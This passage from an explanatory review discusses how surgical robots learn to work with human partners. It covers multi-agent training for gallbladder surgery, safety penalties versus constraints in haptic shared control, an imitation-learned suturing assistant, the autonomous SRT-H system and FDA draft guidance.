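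In five studies, the challenge was teaching an agent a skill that depends on a partner. Recordings of one surgeon's technique are not enough, because the agent must also learn to respond to what the surgeon does next. Colan and colleagues conclude that nobody has a way to simulate everything a human partner might do.

### Training a gripper and a cautery hook together

Scheikl and colleagues tried to avoid needing human data by training two agents with each other. Colan and colleagues' tables list only this study, out of 32, as using reinforcement learning.

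The task is taken from surgery to remove a gallbladder. A gripper lifts the gallbladder away from the liver, and an electrically heated hook, called a cautery hook, cuts the tissue between them. In the researchers' simulation, the organs deform like soft tissue. The gripper starts out holding the gallbladder and has to lift it until a white target comes into view. The hook then has to touch the target to within 5 millimetres. The team fails if it takes longer than about 33 seconds or if the gripper pulls so hard that it loses its hold.

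Each agent controlled one instrument and saw only the camera image. Unlike the partners in Hanabi or Overcooked, the two agents received different rewards. The gripper agent's reward rose when more of the target was visible, and the hook agent's rose as it got closer to the target. Collisions reduced both rewards. Agents given the same reward failed to learn the task, probably because neither could connect the reward to its own movements. Using two agents also kept the number of choices manageable, since each had nine possible actions per step, whereas a single agent moving both instruments would have had 81 (9 × 9).

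The researchers then paired the trained agents with three people: a surgeon with six years' experience, a surgeon in training and a medical student. All three used game controllers and practised until they stopped improving. Every team that included a person succeeded in all ten of its recorded attempts, so the main difference was speed.

| Gripper | Cautery hook | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Agent | 5.3 seconds |
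| Person | Agent | 5.1 to 5.7 seconds |
| Agent | Person | 7.3 to 10.1 seconds |
| Person | Another person | 13.2 to 14.2 seconds |
| Experienced surgeon, switching between the two instruments | | 19.8 seconds |

Mixed teams were faster when the person held the gripper and the agent held the hook. The paper reports a time saving of 56% to 73%, but its own averages give 28% to 44%. The hook is harder for a person to use because it has to follow a more complicated path, and people had to judge depth on a flat screen from the hook's shadow and apparent size. The gripper only has to lift the gallbladder and then hold it still.

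The agents' training also strongly favoured speed. Their discount factor was 0.99 per step and the simulation ran at 30 steps a second, so a reward delayed by one second was worth only 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74 as much. No part of the reward favoured short or smooth movements, and the hook travelled 21% to 33% further when the agent controlled it. Surgeons normally treat a long path as a sign of poor skill, so the agent was faster but not better in every respect.

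Participants rated their workload on NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire on which higher scores mean more demanding work. In the human teams, the surgeon in training rated the workload at 34 with the hook and 17 with the gripper, and the student rated it at 56 with the hook and 37 with the gripper. Workload was lower overall when an agent took one of the instruments, although the hook remained more demanding. Because the scores came from three people who took part on different days, Scheikl and colleagues treat them only as a rough trend.

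The fastest teams used the hook agent, which was less robust than the gripper agent. While people were still practising, the hook agent sometimes could not recover when its human partner did something unexpected, whereas the gripper agent coped with people of every skill level. Scheikl and colleagues attribute this difference to the order in which the agents learned. The hook agent could not improve much until the gripper agent had learned to expose the target. The gripper agent therefore trained with a partner that started out clumsy and improved, while the hook agent did most of its useful learning with a partner that was already competent. Fictitious co-play deliberately varies partners' skill by training an agent with saved early versions of its partners.

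This weakness did little harm because the task was easy. There are few ways to do it, as the researchers acknowledge, so partners had little to agree on. In a real operation, much of the surgeon's value lies in deciding where to cut, but the simulation marked the place with a white ball. It also left out the cutting itself. These simplifications may explain why a team with a person controlling the gripper was no faster than two agents.

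### Two forces on one instrument

When two partners each have their own instrument, a clumsy move by one may only delay the other. In haptic shared control, both apply force to the same instrument and it moves according to the sum:

f = u_H + u_R,

where u_H is the person's force and u_R is the robot's. In October 2026, Zhang, Handwerker and Varga (2026) published a study of this arrangement, *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics*. Its simulated task represents guiding an instrument before it touches tissue. The instrument has to travel along a straight path to a goal, go round an obstacle in the way and return to the path.

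To train the robot, the researchers needed something to produce u_H. They compared two stand-ins for the person. One was a fixed formula that acts like a spring with a damper:

u_H = K(p* − p) + D(v* − v).

Here p and v are the instrument's position and velocity, p* is a point up to 4 centimetres further along the path, and v* is a target velocity. K sets the stiffness of the spring and D the strength of the damping. With K = 0.6 newtons per metre, the spring pulls an instrument that is on the path and moving at the target velocity forward with a force of 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.024 newtons. This partner never learns and doesn't account for the obstacle, so the robot has to steer.

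The other stand-in was a second learning agent. It started with no human data and trained alongside the robot, so each could adapt to the other.

The researchers used three methods to train a robot policy with each stand-in. MADDPG and rMAPPO, two established algorithms, handle safety through a penalty in the reward, while the epigraph method treats it as a constraint. The researchers froze the six policies and tested them with two real operators, who moved a stylus to guide the instrument past a ball-shaped obstacle. Each operator made five attempts with each policy, for a total of 60.

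| Training method | Partner in training | Successes | Average steps | Time in contact with obstacle | Time with forces opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | Fixed | 10 of 10 | 551 | 1.9% | 59% |
| MADDPG | Learned | 9 of 10 | 787 | 0% | 90% |
| rMAPPO | Fixed | 10 of 10 | 625 | 2.1% | 69% |
| rMAPPO | Learned | 7 of 10 | 899 | 0.4% | 99.7% |
| Epigraph | Fixed | 10 of 10 | 543 | 0% | 26% |
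| Epigraph | Learned | 10 of 10 | 668 | 0% | 94% |

With all three methods, the policy that trained with the fixed formula was faster and succeeded in every recorded attempt. The policies that trained with a learned partner pushed against the operators much more of the time.

The likely reason is that two agents that learn together can settle on a division of force that works only for that pair. Suppose the instrument needs a forward force of 0.02 newtons. The robot and its partner could each supply 0.01, or the partner could push forward with 0.04 while the robot brakes with 0.02. The instrument would move the same way in both cases. The reward penalised effort, so the second arrangement would earn a lower reward, but evidently this did not rule it out. In simulation, the forces of the two agents trained by MADDPG or rMAPPO often pointed in opposite directions.

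If a person replaces the learned partner and pushes forward with a gentle 0.01 while the robot still brakes with 0.02, the total is −0.01 and the instrument moves backwards. To move it forward, the person has to push with more than 0.02. The robot and its learned partner had settled into a convention of pushing and braking, like the conventions self-play agents form in Hanabi, but expressed in force instead of hints. A fixed formula can't take part in such a convention because it never adapts to the robot.

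The two agents trained by the epigraph method applied fairly well-matched forces in simulation, but the robot still opposed the real operators 94% of the time.

The results do not show that a crude model of a person is generally better than a learned one, because there were only two operators and the researchers tested just one trained policy for each combination of method and partner. The test may also have favoured the fixed formula. The stylus could not measure how hard an operator pushed, so the researchers calculated the force from the gap between the stylus and the instrument, using another spring-and-damper formula. A robot trained with the fixed formula therefore encountered forces calculated in a similar way during the test, although a person was moving the stylus.

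The fixed partner also did not make the robot more careful. With both penalty-based algorithms, robots trained with the fixed partner spent more time in contact with the obstacle than those trained with a learned partner. A collision did not end the attempt, and the robot succeeded if it reached the goal. This measure would not suit surgery, where reaching the goal by scraping the instrument along an artery would not count as a success.

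Each robot also trained with only one stand-in partner. An obvious next experiment would be to train a robot with many springs of different stiffness and speed, much as Simmons and colleagues used partners with different reaction times in Lunar Lander. The result could show whether the robot needs a partner that resembles a person, or whether it is enough to keep the robot from learning behaviour that works with only one partner.

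### Safety as a penalty or a constraint

The same study compares two ways of teaching an agent not to hit things. The usual way is to subtract points from the reward for each unsafe event, so the agent weighs safety against everything else that earns points. Suppose a short route takes 10 seconds and brushes the obstacle once, while a wide route takes 14 seconds and stays clear. If the penalty for a contact equals 3 seconds, the short route counts as 13 seconds and the agent takes it. If the penalty equals 5 seconds, the short route counts as 15 seconds and the agent takes the wide one. The designer has to set the penalty in advance, and the agent will accept a contact whenever the time saved exceeds it.

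A constraint removes the exchange rate. The epigraph method gives every situation a safety value h, which is negative when the instrument is clear of the obstacle and positive when it touches it or comes within half a millimetre. The method considers roughly the highest value of h that the agent expects from now on, not the total. A long safe stretch therefore can't make up for one collision. It also sets a budget z for the cost of the task, and looks for the smallest z at which some policy satisfies

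max{ highest h, cost − z } ≤ 0.

The larger of the two terms is zero or less only if both are, so the route has to be both safe and within budget. In the example, the short route fails at any budget because its highest h is positive. The wide route passes once z reaches 14, so the agent takes it, no matter how much time the short route would save.

In simulations, the constraint led to safer but wider detours. When agents trained with a ball met a cube for the first time, the rMAPPO agent was in contact with it for 1.1% of the time and the epigraph agent never touched it. With a hollow, cone-shaped obstacle, the figures were 1.75% and zero. But the epigraph agent strayed 26 millimetres from the intended path around the cone, compared with 8 for the rMAPPO agent (as a root mean square, which gives large deviations extra weight). Neither agent got within the required 10 millimetres of the goal.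 With the real operators, the epigraph policies never touched the obstacle in 20 attempts.

A wide detour is safe only if nothing else is in the way. The simulation contained one obstacle in empty space, whereas an instrument inside the abdomen is surrounded by organs. A surgeon may also find it hard to work with a robot that keeps pulling away from the planned path. The designer cannot always forbid contact, because surgeons have to touch and cut tissue, and would then have to specify which contact, and how much force, counts as unsafe.

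The constraint does not guarantee safety, because the agent learns to estimate the highest future h and its estimate can be wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe their collision rates as observations, not formal guarantees. The three methods also differ in their networks and in how they learn, so the constraint may not account for the whole difference in results. The researchers suggest combining the constraint with a separate filter that corrects unsafe commands while the robot is moving.

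### An assistant trained by imitation

Simulated tissue and camera images differ from real ones, which is a problem for agents that learn by trial and error. Several recent surgical robots learn by imitation instead, as the cloned Hanabi and Overcooked players did. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* to build an assistant for open surgery, where the surgeon works by hand through a larger cut.

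When a surgeon closes a wound with one continuous thread, an assistant has to catch the loose thread after every stitch and hold it taut. Researchers recorded 160 demonstrations of this task, less than an hour in total, by having a person steer a cheap robot arm. They trained four models to copy the movements. In a test where a person held the thread still, the best model grasped it in 75% of attempts.

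The robot did better with a surgeon. Working together on a silicone model, the two completed 23 of 25 stitches (92%). The robot was no more capable than before, but the surgeon could nudge the thread a few millimetres towards the gripper, as surgeons do for human assistants, so many small misses no longer mattered. Testing the robot alone had therefore underestimated the team. Many self-play agents showed the opposite pattern, doing well in tests with machines and badly with people.

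The surgeon did most of the adjusting, though, and twice the gripper missed by so much that the surgeon would have had to put down an instrument to correct it. If each stitch succeeds 92% of the time, independently of the others, the robot will complete five in a row about two times in three (0.92⁵ ≈ 0.66), close to the three rounds out of five that it completed. It would complete 20 in a row only about 19% of the time. A surgeon who has to watch for the next failure may not save much effort.

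### The gallbladder robot from Johns Hopkins

The surgeon still handles the needle when using the assistant that Wang and colleagues built, but SRT-H, from a team led from Johns Hopkins University, does the surgeon's work itself. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *SRT-H* that it completed one stage of gallbladder removal without human help on all eight pig gallbladders they tested. The organs were outside the animals' bodies, and the robot had not trained on any of them.

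The stage consists of closing off two tubes with clips and cutting them. *ImitateCholec*, which describes the training data, divides it into 17 tasks and reports more than 18,000 demonstrations, about 20 hours in all, recorded on 34 pig gallbladders. Small error rates add up across the tasks, as with the Hanabi clones. If the robot succeeded at each task 99% of the time and could not recover from a mistake, it would fail in about 16% of operations (1 − 0.99¹⁷).

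The developers therefore taught the robot to recover from mistakes. The system has two layers, according to the project's web page, Johns Hopkins' *SRT-H* (2025). The upper layer looks at the scene and issues an instruction in ordinary words, which the lower layer turns into movement. The instruction names the next task or, if something has gone wrong, gives a correction such as "move the right gripper away from me". To provide examples of recovery, the people recording demonstrations deliberately put the robot into bad positions, such as a missed grasp, and then showed it how to get out of them.

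Surgeons do almost all their work before and after the robot acts. People supply the demonstrations beforehand and watch during the operation. They can still intervene by speaking, because the lower layer takes its instructions in words. Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig* gives the example of telling the robot to move its left arm a bit to the left. Being able to correct it by speech makes SRT-H more directable than most of the agents described so far. The instructions it generates for itself could also make it more observable, if the surgeon could see them before the robot moved.

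Nobody intervened in the eight successes, so they do not test this partnership. They don't show how quickly a surgeon would notice a clip heading for the wrong tube, or whether a spoken correction would come in time. According to Electronics360, the robot was slower than a human surgeon, which would give a supervisor longer to react. But the experience of Patriot crews suggests that people find it hard to watch a reliable machine and then take over suddenly.

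Eight operations are also too few to show that the robot is reliable. A robot that failed 31% of the time would still have a 5% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. Surgeons in the United States remove about 700,000 gallbladders a year, so even a much lower failure rate would harm many patients.

### What the regulator requires

The United States is still developing its rules for such robots. In September 2026 the FDA published 50 pages of draft guidance on the evidence it wants from companies that apply to sell robotically assisted surgical devices. The draft covers delays between command and movement, control of the instruments, software, clinical data and training, among other topics (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*). Surgical robots are also among the FDA's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI,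 surgical robots next year*).

The FDA is still gathering views on autonomy. It held a public workshop on 2 and 3 December 2026 about robots that act autonomously or that surgeons operate remotely. The FDA's announcement, *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026), gives the aims as understanding users' experience better and exchanging ideas on how to weigh benefits against risks. The agency has authorised more than 50 robotic systems, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's report on the workshop, *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise of autonomous, teleoperative capabilities*.

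RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups want changes to the draft, including answers to questions about animal testing and evaluation in simulation. A simulated test of a learned assistant would need a simulated surgeon as well as simulated tissue. A company could choose a simulated surgeon that happens to suit its robot, so a regulator would need to know how closely that simulation resembles the surgeons who will use the robot.
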